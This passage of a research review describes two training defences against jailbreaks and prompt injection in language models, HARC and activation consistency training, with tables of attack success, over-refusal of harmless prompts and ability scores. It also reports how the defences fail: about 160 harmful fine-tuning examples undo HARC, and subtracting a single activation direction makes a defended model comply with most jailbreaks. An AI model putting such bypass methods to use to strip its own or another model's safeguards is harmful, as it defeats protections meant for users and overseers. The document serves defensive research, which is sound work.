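where m is a target value. With a target of 0.5, for example, cosines of 0.4 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, most of it for the missing refusal signal. For harmless requests, the method penalises any positive value of either cosine. Two further terms teach the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

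The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Jailbreak success is the average over four methods, and ability is the average over five benchmarks.

| Model and training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless but dangerous-sounding questions refused | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8 |
| Llama, ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 64.7 |
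| Llama, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0 |
| Qwen, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 71.4 |
| Qwen, ordinary refusal training | 25.7% | 33.9% | 63.0 |
| Qwen, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 71.7 |

This is a much better trade-off than adding a constant refusal vector, but the coupling may not account for all of the improvement, because the ordinary refusal training used the same prompts without a term to keep harmless answers close to the original model's. That term alone could prevent many unnecessary refusals.

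The method needs some signal, so it had little effect on the jailbreak that suppressed both signals. That jailbreak's success rate against Llama fell only from 35% to 29%. The method did better in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, where the same jailbreak's success rate fell from 68.8% to 24.2% and the rates for the other three fell below 1%. Combining HARC with preference training lowered the average success rate to 1.5% in the smaller Llama model but raised it to 26% in Qwen.

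HARC's main drawback is that anyone who can train the model can easily undo the defence, using about 160 harmful examples. The researchers think this is because HARC changes only a small part of the model's internal state, which they also think is why it preserves general ability. They didn't test it against attackers who know how it works.

### Making disguised requests look plain

Activation consistency training starts from the observation that a model often refuses a plain harmful request but answers a disguised version. It trains the model to have the same activations for both. In May 2026, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, applied it to five reasoning models with up to 20 billion parameters. The two prompts may share no words, but both end with the same few template tokens, usually about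 six. At those tokens, the method minimises

the sum over layers and tokens of ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²,

where h is the activation in the model during training and h₀ the activation in the original model. The training set for jailbreaks contained only about 100 pairs of prompts, plus 100 harmless prompts to limit side effects.

Afterwards, known jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time in four of the five models. The team also trained a separate attacking model against each defended one. These attackers succeeded almost every time against the undefended models but almost never against three of the defended ones. Training the models on complete answers instead of activations gave less protection against these attackers. The defended models scored a few points lower on MMLU.

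The method was less consistent against prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions that the model shouldn't follow. On one benchmark, injections against GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 29.6% of the time with this method, compared with 4.4% after training on complete answers. The method did better against a trained attacker, whose injections succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% after training on complete answers. Neither method protected Gemma-4-E4B from a trained attacker.

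The training acts on tokens before the reasoning begins, so it may make refusal depend less on what the model then writes. Shah and colleagues tested this by replacing a defended model's reasoning with compliant reasoning from the original model. The models trained on activations still refused, while those trained on complete answers often complied. By contrast, compliant reasoning reversed about half of the refusals in the DeepSeek model that Yang and colleagues studied.

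Yet one direction per layer still controlled the new refusals. The team calculated it by subtracting the original Qwen3-8B's average activation from the trained version's. Adding this direction at high strength made the original model refuse almost all jailbreaks, and subtracting it made the trained model comply with most of them. Adding it at moderate strength caused almost no refusals of harmless prompts, but at the highest strength the model refused about 21% of them. A model can therefore become much more robust to hostile prompts while its refusals remain just as easy to control by changing its activations. Shah and colleagues leave open whether the defence survives further training.
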